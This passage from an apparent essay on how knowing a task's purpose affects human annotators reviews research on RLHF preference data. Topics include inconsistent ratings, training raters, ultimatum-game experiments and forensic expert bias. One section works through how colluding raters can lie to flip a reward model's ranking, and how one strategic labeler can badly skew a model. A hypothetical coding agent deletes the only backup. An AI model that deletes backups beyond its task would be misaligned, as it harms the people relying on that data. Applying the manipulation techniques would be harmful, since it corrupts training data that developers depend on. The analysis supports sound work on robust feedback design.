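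Coyne proposes splitting annotation into separate tasks, each with its own question, annotators and way of combining answers. A developer might ask pharmacists about doses and a sample of the public about offensive words, instead of asking everyone which answer is better. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how to weigh an accurate dose against an offensive word. Coyne accepts this, but notes that any single score already reflects such a decision, even if nobody made it deliberately.

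### When people form a preference as they answer

People who answer surveys often do not have the preferences they are asked to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should treat preference data as a survey measurement and check what it measures before deciding how to combine it.

The researchers looked for cases in which the same person had rated the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one annotator rated the same exchange three times, in which a chatbot answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. The scores were 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful various requests are, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded request with the same meaning. Such extremes were unusual,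 but for three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish several causes of inconsistent ratings. Someone who rates a greeting at 10 and later at 100 probably has no real opinion of it. Someone who gives different scores to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model may have thought it balanced one day and evasive another. That person has a reason for each score but forms the preference while answering. Others may just have misread the task. The researchers sorted 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM by hand and attributed 25 to a lack of opinion and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. Forty-four cases are too few to show how common each cause is, and another reader might have sorted them differently.

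The choice of annotators affects the labels. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent annotators rated requests as about 13 points more harmful on average. But consistency is an imperfect sign of quality, because an annotator who gives almost every request 100 will look very consistent. Such annotators could account for some of the difference. The researchers do not know whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

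An annotator can also be consistent and still answer a different question from the one the developer meant. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. If someone asks a chatbot how to cope with losing a job, these three people could each prefer a different answer and choose it every time, so repeating the question would not reveal the misunderstanding. Telling them what the chatbot is for might prevent it, and so might replacing "helpful" with a more specific word.

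General questions about preferences can be a poor guide to specific choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used the PRISM dataset to compare what people said they wanted with the answers they rated highly. The 1,396 participants first rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. People who gave a quality high priority tended to favour models that other participants saw as strong on it, but they did not favour answers whose text scored higher on the researchers' measures of that quality. Length, formatting and the language of refusals, which the survey had not mentioned, were at least as closely related to the ratings as those measures.

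Specific comments were more informative. Chen and colleagues found that participants who had asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. A developer setting the length of a chatbot's answers would therefore learn more by asking people whether the last answer was too long than by asking what they value in general.

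These findings weaken the case for blinding when the label is a preference. Blinding protects an existing judgment from distortion by outside information. But if people form the preference while answering, the wording of the question will influence it even if they don't know how the label will be used, and that influence may then be a matter of chance.

### Teaching people to judge as the algorithm assumes

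When people don't answer the way an algorithm assumes they will, developers usually change the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried changing how people answer instead. They studied comparisons of short sequences of actions, where an algorithm has to assume what people mean by "better".

Participants learned a simple driving game. A vehicle lost a point for most moves, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. They then watched pairs of clips, usually three moves long, and chose the better one. Suppose the first vehicle collects three coins while driving away from the destination and scores 0, while the second drives straight towards it and scores −3. There are two reasonable ways to compare them:

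- Partial return is the number of points scored during the clip. By this measure the first vehicle did better. The most common formula, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, gives a 95% probability that people will prefer it.
- Regret measures how much the vehicle's choices cost it. In this game, it is the best total the vehicle could have reached from the start of the clip, minus the points it scored and the best total it can still reach afterwards. If driving straight ahead was the best route, the second vehicle has no regret, while the first has wasted moves and will have to turn back.

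An algorithm that assumes people judge clips by one measure can infer the wrong preferences if they use the other. It might infer from a preference for the second clip that people dislike coins. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing participants the relevant number beside each clip, training them to work it out themselves, or rewording the question. They compared each group with people who received no such help.

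| What the researchers changed | People per group | Fit with partial return | Fit with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the number beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Clearly better | Clearly better |
| Trained people to work it out | 10 | Clearly better | Clearly better |
| Trained people, then switched to a different game | 10 | Clearly better | No improvement |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly better | Too small a change to rule out chance |

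Showing participants the number had an effect even though nobody told them to use it. But a developer couldn't do this in practice, because the researchers could calculate the number only by knowing exactly how many points everything was worth. Developers collect preferences because nobody can write down what people value as exact points.

Training is more practical, but its effect did not always carry over to a new task. In one experiment, people learned to judge by either partial return or regret in the driving game, then judged clips from a different game with a spaceship and new scoring. Training in partial return influenced their choices in the second game, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out. They also found that people without training already judged roughly in line with regret, so the training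 had less room to help.

Rewording the question takes the least effort. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", the researchers asked some people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes moved answers slightly towards partial return. In a later version of the game, tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, and the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider where the vehicle ended up, even by luck. Answers instead moved clearly towards regret, which ignores luck. This suggests that developers should test a new question before relying on it.

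In most of the experiments, an algorithm that learned from the adjusted answers more often found a nearly perfect way to play. But the algorithm did worse with answers from people trained in partial return than with answers from untrained people, even though the trained people's answers fitted its assumption more closely.

The evidence is also thin. Apart from the experiment that displayed the numbers, each group had 9 or 10 people. The researchers excluded anyone who seemed not to understand the game or who chose a clip with the worst possible ending, which removed 33 of the 60 participants in the first experiment on wording. The results therefore come from people who understood the task well, which may not be true of many annotators.

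Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference between these measures largely disappears when people compare single chatbot answers. It matters more for AI systems that carry out long tasks. Suppose two coding agents both fix a bug, but one deletes the only backup along the way and happens not to need it. An annotator who judges the results may call it a tie, while one who judges the decisions will strongly prefer the careful agent. A developer who wants careful agents should tell annotators to judge the decisions.

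### Whether this replaces people's preferences

One objection to training annotators to give a certain kind of answer is that the developer ends up measuring its own preferences. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) makes a broader version of this criticism. Developers often present RLHF as a way to learn what people value, but they tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour, then filter out or merge their disagreements. The paper therefore describes RLHF as partly a survey and partly content moderation, because it also determines what a system may produce. It finds that RLHF falls short of the usual standards for surveys, and that the developers' norms are hard for outsiders to examine.

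Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that they do not try to change what people value, only how people express it. A participant who wants the vehicle to reach its destination still wants this after learning to calculate regret, and the algorithm can now infer it from the answer. This is convincing in the driving game, because the researchers had told everyone what each coin and move was worth and could compare what the algorithm learned with the true scoring.

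No such answer sheet exists for a chatbot. If annotators prefer cautious medical answers after a developer trains them to, the training may have helped them express a concern they already had, or it may have taught them to repeat the developer's view. The labels would look the same either way, and the annotators themselves might not be able to tell which had happened.

How much this matters depends on what the developer says the labels represent. A company that wants to apply its own policy may train annotators as thoroughly as it likes, as long as it does not present the resulting labels as the public's opinion. If it wants to know what the public thinks, the same training would defeat the purpose. Coyne similarly argues that developers who claim to defer to annotators while keeping most of the control may appear to have passed on responsibility that is still theirs.

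Telling annotators which question to answer is also different from telling them which answers are good. The instruction "Judge the decisions, not the luck" prevents people who care only about results from saying so, but annotators can still disagree about which decision was better. "Prefer the agent that asks permission" leaves them much less to judge, because it tells them which decision to favor.

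Developers can limit the damage by asking more than one question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of preferences for different measures. In their lottery example, people who judge outcomes will say that winning is better than losing, while people who judge decisions will say that buying a ticket was a mistake. An algorithm trained only on the first group's answers might buy tickets, and one trained only on the second's might not learn that winning is good. A developer could also leave a random group of annotators untrained and compare their choices with everyone else's. A large gap would show the developer where to ask annotators for their reasons, though it would not prove that the training had changed anyone's values.

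## Whether people who know the use bend their judgments

Telling annotators what their labels are for helps them answer the right question, but also gives them a reason to skew their answers in a direction they favour. For example, an annotator who thinks chatbots refuse too many requests might rate refusals more harshly after learning that the ratings will train a chatbot. In experiments with a bargaining game, people who knew they were training an AI changed their choices. Whether this spoils the data depends on what the developer hoped to learn.

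### Turning down money to teach an AI

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people tend to reject offers below about 30% of the total.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, found that people who were told their responses would train an AI rejected more unfair offers than a control group that heard nothing about training. The researchers recruited 217 people through Prolific and assigned them to the two groups at random. They told the training group that they would meet the AI in a later session. Each person responded to 24 offers to split $10, half from an AI and half from another person. The responder's share ranged from $1 to $6, and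 the researchers counted $3 or less as unfair. The two groups treated fair offers much the same.

Rejecting an offer cost participants little. They received 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost them 15 cents, and only if that round was chosen. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, so the effect might shrink if training an AI cost someone a day's pay.

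The bonus was due to rise to 15% in the later session, so participants may simply have wanted better offers for themselves. To check, the researchers ran a second experiment with 339 people. One group trained an AI that they would meet again, another trained an AI that only other people would meet, and a control group heard nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, with no clear difference between the two. Both also accepted fewer fair offers, apparently because they turned down more offers of $4.

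In every round, the training groups saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the offer would train an AI, while the control groups saw neither. This makes the result harder to interpret, since some participants may have become stricter because they felt watched, not because they wanted to teach the AI.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same game, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. Participants again changed their behaviour to train a fair AI, whether or not they could benefit from it. The researchers then invited them to play again and told them that no AI would learn from their responses. Those who had trained an AI kept up the changed behaviour, which the researchers take as a sign that it had become a habit. If annotators form habits in the same way, moving them to a project with a different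 purpose will not restore their original judgments.

### Whether people think it through

In those experiments the AI was learning to make offers. For *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman, Ho and Kool had some participants train an AI to respond to offers that they or other participants would make in a later session. With this change, a selfish person should accept low offers. Doing so earned a little money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers too, which would let people keep most of the money when they made offers to it later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. From three experiments, the researchers concluded that people training an AI relied more on intuition than on deliberate calculation.

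Earlier research on the game gives this reading some support. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* found that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking accepted more offers. But a pattern across people doesn't show that any particular rejection was thoughtless. Someone who decided after careful thought that an AI should not accept unfair treatment would reject the same offers as someone who was merely annoyed by them. The 2025 experiments provide good evidence that people were not maximising their earnings, but weaker evidence that they rejected offers without thinking.

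The researchers did not ask participants in the 2024 experiments about their motives. In the WashU news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool said that the participants may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

### Distortion or a considered view

Treiman and colleagues present the change as a problem for algorithms that try to learn unbiased human preferences. This framing treats what people do when no AI is learning from them as their real preference. That is the right standard for some purposes. For example, a company predicting how customers will react to a low offer needs to know what they do in ordinary life, and responses from people who know they are training an AI would make customers seem harder to please than they are.

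A company building an AI to make the offers needs to know what people think the AI should offer. Many drivers break the speed limit but would not want a self-driving car to learn this from them. If they slowed down while the car was learning, the data would be less accurate about how they usually drive but would better reflect how they think the car should drive. Someone who would accept $2 from a stranger may likewise believe that an AI dealing with thousands of people should offer more.

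The persistence of the habit counts against this charitable reading, since a person who was stricter only because of a view about AI had no reason to stay strict once no AI was learning. The researchers also did not tell participants how the AI would learn, which they needed to know to form a considered view. An AI that tries to maximise its own earnings might respond to rejections by offering more, while one that copies people's responses would learn to reject offers itself. Treiman and colleagues expect people would adapt if they knew, for instance by becoming more punitive towards an AI that maximises its own rewards.

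A developer may not want annotators' own views in the labels, even carefully considered ones. Most people agree that an even split is fair in the ultimatum game, but Treiman and colleagues point out that people disagree about whether donated kidneys should be allocated by age, urgency or time spent waiting. If each annotator adjusts the labels towards a personal idea of fairness without saying so, the developer gets a mixture of standards that nobody chose. In Coyne's terms, these annotators would be exercising authority on a project that had asked them only for evidence.

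A developer who wants people's views about how an AI should behave can ask for them openly. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* describes five studies, with 2,508 recruits, of a game in which members of a group harvest trees, possibly with help from an AI assistant. Participants chose whether the assistant should give priority to the worst-off member or maximize the group's total harvest. The veil of ignorance is the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it. A developer could borrow this idea by telling annotators exactly what their answers will decide, but not whether they stand to gain.

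### How a false answer can change the winner

Strategic reporting, in which people misreport a preference to influence the result, is a more calculated way to bend a judgment.

Bending a judgment can work because a reward model usually combines comparisons without data on who made them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences a comparison but is missing from the model's data. They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Suppose 80% of its users come from well-off families and find it a slight nuisance to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The other 20% need the information to afford college. Answers that mention the grant lose four out of five comparisons, and the data don't record how much it matters to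 the students who need it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers as a voting rule called the Borda count would. In a Borda count, each voter ranks all the options, and an option earns one point for every option ranked below it. When raters compare pairs of answers instead, the equivalent score is an answer's average probability of beating the others, and the reward model ranks answers by that score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any reward, so real reward models will follow the rule only roughly.

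Suppose five raters judge three answers. Three of them honestly rank A first, B second and C last. The other two honestly rank B first, A second and C last. If everyone tells the truth, A wins by a point. But the two who prefer B can falsely rank C above A:

| Answer | Points if everyone is honest | Points if two raters lie |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 | 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 | 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 |
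| C | 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 |

B now wins, although three of the five raters prefer A. The two raters compared A with B truthfully and lied only about A and C, a comparison that looks irrelevant to the contest. If all five raters compare every pair, the lie also changes the rewards that best fit the data, putting B about 0.3 points ahead of A. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model then predicts a 58% chance that people will prefer B to A, even though only 40% of these raters did.

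### What a strategic rater has to know

The two raters need to know a lot for this to work. They must realise that the developer combines different comparisons into a single scale, because someone who thinks each pair stands alone has no reason to lie about A and C. They must also know roughly what the others think. If the three supporters of A had ranked C second instead of B, the same lie would leave A with 6 points, C with 5 and B with 4, so it would only have helped C, the answer the liars liked least. Each also needs the other to lie, because a single liar produces a 7–7 tie.

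Few annotators on a large project have this much information, because they see a small share of the comparisons and rarely know how others have voted. But cruder forms of manipulation require less knowledge. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and suspects that two others will give it 6. If the developer averages the ratings, an honest rating produces a score of 5, while a rating of 0 produces a 4, closer to the 3 the rater wants. The rater only has to guess that the others will rate the answer higher.

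Each NVIDIA annotator could veto a pair of answers, which offered an even simpler way to influence the results. An annotator who knew about the veto could have removed any pair that seemed likely to get a result they didn't want, without knowing how the others had ranked it. Leaving the veto out of the guidelines may have protected the data.

Conitzer and colleagues agree that voters may have less incentive to manipulate a result when they don't know how others will vote or which voting rule applies. But they warn that designers often cannot ensure that voters lack this information, just as they often cannot keep a computer system secure by hiding how it works. Annotators talk to each other, and NVIDIA eventually published its aggregation rule.

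This suggests treating the purpose and the aggregation rule differently. Annotators who know the purpose may have a motive to bend their answers, but they also need some idea of the rule to bend them efficiently. Since hardly anyone would refuse a job because of the rule, a developer can withhold the rule until the labels are collected without undermining consent. The developer should still fix an obvious weakness, such as a one-person veto, instead of relying on secrecy.

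*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) goes further and describes annotators as "strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule". The mathematics shows that an annotator could benefit from lying, but not that someone earning a few dollars for a batch of comparisons would bother to work out how. People with strong views about a chatbot's politics, or a stake in how it describes a product, are more likely to make the effort. Researchers do not seem to have measured how often paid annotators do so.

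### Feedback methods that resist lying

Combining the answers differently can remove some of the reward for lying. In the example from Conitzer and colleagues, the developer could use the median, the middle rating, instead of the average. The median of 3, 6 and 6 is 6, and it stays 6 if the first rater changes the 3 to a 0. A rater who only wants the result to be as close as possible to their true rating never gains by misreporting it. Voting theorists call a rule with this property strategyproof.

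A classic theorem in voting theory shows that every reasonable voting rule for choosing among three or more options sometimes rewards dishonesty. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) recommends that developers state which desirable property their aggregation method gives up. It says that majority voting on each comparison gives up strategyproofness, the guarantee that voters can't gain by lying. On a single comparison, though, lying can only help the answer the voter likes less. The incentive to lie appears when the developer combines the results of several comparisons.

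*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who report false preferences to influence the finished model. It shows that existing methods allow this, and that in the worst case a single strategic labeler can make the model almost arbitrarily bad. In its example, one labeler disagrees with everyone else and gains influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including that labeler, cares about. Making a method completely strategyproof, so that labelers gain nothing by misreporting, can involve very large tradeoffs.

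They also proved that a method that removes every incentive to lie can, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of labelers. This is because such a method must either always follow one particular labeler, who may disagree with everyone else, or always choose between the same two options, which everyone may dislike. Labelers who mostly agree would lose much less.

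Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a compromise. Their method estimates each labeler's preferences separately, then takes the median for each feature. Suppose five labelers value short answers at 1, 2, 2, 3 and 10. The average is 3.6 and the median is 2. If the last labeler exaggerates and reports 100, the average rises to 21.6 but the median stays at 2. Because each estimate is uncertain, the method computes a range of plausible medians and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable one. Labelers still have a small incentive to lie, but it shrinks as each one provides more comparisons.

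The method relies on strong assumptions, including that each labeler's preferences follow a simple formula, and it needs a lot of varied data from every labeler. NVIDIA's annotators provided only about 20 to 30 judgments on average, which is probably too few to estimate anyone's preferences reliably. A smaller group of long-term annotators would suit the method better, but they would also have more time to discover how the system works.

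Another option is to pick one labeler at random and follow that person's preferences, a rule called random dictatorship. Nobody gains by lying, because a labeler's answers matter only if that labeler is picked, and then honest answers produce the result they want. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule as its main example of a strategyproof way to combine preferences. The rule treats labelers equally before the draw, but the labeler picked may have unusual views.

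A developer can reward accuracy when someone can check the answers later. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider a navigation app whose users compare two AI-generated descriptions of the traffic. The app gives every user the same weight at first. Once road sensors show which description was right, it adjusts each user's weight according to how accurate their answers were. Users who want influence over future results then do best by reporting what they believe. Hao and Duan prove that the total shortfall, compared with relying on the most accurate user from the start, grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Taking the median instead lacks this guarantee, because it never gives full weight to the most accurate user, even if everyone is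 honest.

Sensors can later confirm whether a report of a traffic jam was true, but they can't confirm which of two poems was better. Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks lack such checks. They also describe misreporting outside the laboratory. Weather forecasters may exaggerate the chance of rain to increase their influence on a combined forecast, and a substantial number of Mechanical Turk workers lie about their background or the devices they own to get access to better-paid tasks. Those workers lie to get the job, not to change what a model learns, which suggests that pay is a more common motive for dishonesty than a wish to shape AI.

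Developers can also look for signs of disagreement instead of trying to prevent lies. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested the models on comparisons collected by Anthropic. In half of these, people chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A model that scored each answer by the low end of its range did so for 13.4%, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. A developer can tell from a wide range that people judged an answer differently, but not whether some of them were lying.

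### Managers and expert witnesses

People also bend judgments without planning to manipulate a system, for example when managers rate their staff. Jawahar and Williams combined the results of earlier studies in *Where All the Children Are Above Average* (1997) and found that performance ratings are more lenient when they affect pay or promotion than when they are used for research or staff development.

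A manager who knows that a low score will cost someone a raise may inflate the score to avoid an argument, keep a useful employee or be kind. If every manager added half a point to every score, the company could still tell who was best. But when some managers are more lenient than others, employees with strict managers lose raises to equally good employees with generous ones. Similarly, an AI reward model uses only the differences between answers' scores, so an annotator who is equally generous to every answer does no harm. But if a developer plans to release a model once its average safety rating reaches 4 out of 5, even uniform leniency could lead to a release that stricter ratings would have prevented.

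Knowing how their judgments will be used can bend professional experts' judgments too. In many American trials, the prosecution and the defence each hire their own psychologists to assess how dangerous an offender is. Each side may choose experts who already favour it, so disagreement between the experts in real cases doesn't prove that being hired by one side changed their judgments.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, used deception to separate the two explanations. They offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on assessing sexually violent offenders. In return, the experts agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing many cases. Weeks later, 108 of them came back and met a real attorney. They all scored the same four files, but some believed they were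 working for the prosecution and others for the defence, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

Forensic experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which means that, if the scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert gave a higher score than about 80% of the defence experts. Other differences were smaller, and not every expert showed a bias. The effect was clearer on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which leaves more to the expert's judgment, than on a more standardised measure of the risk of reoffending.

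This is one of the most relevant findings for people who judge AI, because the experts were trained and had a duty to be impartial, and the only difference was who they thought the client was. A red-teamer whose firm works for the developer might similarly rate a fault as less serious than a red-teamer working for a regulator would. The effect is likely to be weaker for the many annotators who, unlike an expert hired by one side of a dispute, have no opponent and don't know what the client hopes to hear.

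More recent results are mixed. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess a statement in a case of alleged child sexual abuse. Each participant imagined being hired by the defence, the court or a lawyer supporting the prosecution. Ratings of the statement's credibility did not differ significantly between the three groups, but participants working for the defence emphasised evidence against the statement more than those on the prosecution side did. Having half the participants compare each piece of evidence with several explanations in a table did not measurably reduce this bias. Otzipka and Volbert also review two earlier studies in which attempts to make people consider alternatives had little or no effect.

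Telling raters to be objective is unlikely to be enough. According to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, forensic evaluators notice bias more readily in their colleagues than in themselves, and think willpower and introspection can correct it. Annotators told to ignore the client's wishes may be just as confident that they have.

Hiding the client until people have accepted the work would not remove every bias. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in death penalty cases. Nobody would work only for the prosecution, but 9% would work only for the defence, or only for the defence and the court. That group opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. Another 20% would refuse all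 such work. So even if knowing the client did not affect how experts score a case, it would still affect which experts take it.

### Recording a judgment before learning more

Forensic scientists have developed a way to limit bias without permanently withholding information from examiners. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* reports that handwriting experts who hear that a suspect has confessed are more likely to conclude that the suspect wrote a signature, even though the confession may be false. The confession is relevant to the trial, but the examiner doesn't need it to compare two handwriting samples.

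Under sequential unmasking, examiners receive information in stages and record their findings before each new stage. A DNA analyst, for example, studies the sample from the crime scene and writes down what it shows before seeing the suspect's DNA profile. Analysts may revise their first finding after learning more, but they must keep the original and explain the change. A court can then see which conclusions the analyst reached before and after learning whom the police suspected.

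A company that moderates online posts could use the same method:

1. Before the work starts, it tells annotators what kind of client they are working for and what broad uses the labels may have, so that anyone who objects can refuse.
2. The annotators mark whether each post contains an insult, and the software locks their answers.
3. The company explains that it may suspend people who post insults, and asks whether each writer deserves it.
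4. Annotators can propose changes to their first answers, with a reason. The company keeps both versions.

Suppose an annotator marks 100 posts as insults and, after the explanation, wants to withdraw 15 of those labels. If the reasons are all about the penalty, the company learns that the annotator objects to the penalty, and can keep the original labels. If the annotator had overlooked a joke, the company can correct the label. The company could not tell these cases apart if it asked only once, after the explanation. The procedure also deals with the worry behind *Shannon v. United States*, that knowing the consequences will influence people's findings, while still letting annotators comment on the consequences.

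The order matters because an annotator who learns about suspensions after the first post will remember them when labelling the second. The company should wait until the end of a batch to explain the penalty, then either give the next batch to new people or accept that the annotators are no longer blind. The habit that Treiman and colleagues found is another reason to collect the blind answers first. Some annotators will guess the use anyway, as some of Chandler and Kapelner's workers guessed they were looking at cells.

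Sequential unmasking is also less useful for questions whose answer depends on the use. When raters label possible threats, the right label depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, so the company could ask for a probability in the first stage and a yes or no in the second. But if it asks whether a chatbot's answer is "appropriate", it has to tell raters at the start what the chatbot is for, because they can't make a useful judgment without knowing that.

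Consent and blinding conflict most directly over the client's identity, which is what people most want to know and what biased the forensic experts. Neal's survey suggests a way to reconcile them, since 68% of the 206 psychologists would accept work from the prosecution, the defence or the court. An intermediary could ask such experts to agree to work for any of the three, then have them score the case before revealing who was paying. For AI, the intermediary could tell red-teamers that the client is the developer, a competitor or a regulator. Anyone unwilling to work for one of them could decline, and the rest would rate each fault before learning who the client was.

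## Whether people take less care when consequences are hidden or shared

Hiding the client's identity from red-teamers until they have scored every fault may protect the scores from bias. It could also make the red-teamers less careful, because people may try less hard when they cannot see whom their work affects. The jurors in *Caldwell* knew what was at stake, but could expect another court to correct their mistakes.

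Hidden and shared consequences could therefore each make people less careful, for different reasons. Researchers have tested both in laboratory experiments using small sums of money, mice, electric shocks and circuit boards. None of the experiments involved people judging AI, and most measured how selfishly or obediently people behaved rather than how well they found faults.

### Choosing not to look

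Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, gave participants a chance to avoid learning how a choice would affect someone else. One player, the decider, chose option A or option B, and a second player received whatever the choice produced. The game had two versions:

| Decider's choice | Decider gets | Other player gets in version 1 | Other player gets in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
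| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

In version 1, a decider can give up $1 to make the other player $4 better off. When deciders knew they were playing version 1, 74% did so. Another group knew only that the two versions were equally likely, and could click a button at no cost to find out which one they were playing. According to Spiekermann's *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (2013), 44% of them didn't click.

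Among the deciders in this group who were playing version 1, only 37% chose B, the generous option. The half who had not looked all took the $6. Three-quarters of those who had looked chose B, about the same share as when everybody knew.

Some people may have skipped the information only to avoid an extra click or a wait for the answer. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed this explanation by giving deciders two folders, one that revealed the other player's payments and one that did not. Opening either took the same effort. They also arranged the payments so that even they could not tell who had chosen what. Generous choices in version 1 fell from 78% to 22%, and 53% of those who could avoid the information did so. The experiment had only 27 deciders, so the percentages are imprecise, but the pattern was the same.

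*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 results from experiments of this type, with 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. On average, 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their actions would affect others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid this information than when the experimenters provided it. That is less than half the drop Dana and colleagues found, but it is still large given that participants could have seen the information with a click.

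Researchers disagree about why people avoid learning how their choices affect others. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others, and that not knowing gives them an excuse. Vu and colleagues also found evidence consistent with excuse-seeking. Drawing on his work with Weiss, Spiekermann suggests more charitably that some people sincerely think fairness requires less of them when they are unsure what their choice will do.

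Uncertainty about the rules can provide a similar excuse. In an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez that Spiekermann describes, one player could split $10 equally, keep $8, or toss a coin to decide between the two. Of the players given this choice, who stood to gain from the coin, 81% considered the toss fair, compared with 51% of the players on the receiving end. An annotator paid by the task might likewise sincerely believe that "check facts where necessary" requires very few checks.

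These results suggest that letting people look up information is a poor substitute for telling them. A "learn more" link that explains a project's purpose is much like the button in Dana and colleagues' experiment, and the people who most need to know that a careless label could hurt someone may be the least likely to click it. Similarly, a programmer who can approve an AI agent's request without expanding it may not check which files the command will delete.

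### When the employer keeps the secret

Nearly all the evidence on wilful ignorance comes from people who could have found out the consequences of their choices. Ismail, who transcribed Somali recordings for Appen, didn't have that option. The selfishness of people who did is not evidence that annotators are looking for an excuse when a company doesn't tell them how their work will be used.

Imposed ignorance can still make care pointless. Suppose Dana and colleagues had removed the button. Options A and B would each give the other player $1 or $5 with equal probability, an average of $3, so even a very generous decider would have no reason to pay $1 for B. The decider would be as kind as before but wouldn't know which option was better for the other player.

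Suppose an annotator has time to check the facts thoroughly in only 20 of today's 200 answers, and 20 of the answers will help train a chatbot for hospital patients. If the annotator knew which ones they were, they would gladly spend the time on those. Without knowing, they will probably put the same effort into whichever answers look doubtful, and may miss a confident but wrong answer about a drug.

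In the closest experiment on withholding a task's purpose, Chandler and Kapelner found that workers who were not told the purpose marked cells about as accurately as those who knew they were looking for tumours. But every image called for the same care, so knowing the purpose could not have helped workers decide where to concentrate. The experimenters also did not tell any workers that a mistake could hurt a patient.

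Deliberate ignorance is probably a bigger problem among people with more power. An executive can decide not to read the appendix of a red-teaming report, and a product manager can avoid asking a vendor where its labels come from. Unlike Ismail, both can ask someone who is obliged to answer.

### "It will happen anyway"

Someone who knows the consequences of a choice may still feel that the outcome doesn't depend on what they choose. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) tested this in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* with 252 people, mostly students, who could earn €10 by agreeing to have a healthy young mouse killed. The participants first watched a video of mice dying from gas.

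Some participants decided alone whether to have one mouse killed in exchange for €10. Others were in groups of eight with eight mice, and chose at the same time without talking. Each group member who agreed to the killing earned €10, and if even one agreed, all eight mice died. Of those deciding alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups, and no group saved its mice. The mice were left over from animal research and the laboratory would otherwise have killed them all, but participants learned this only afterwards.

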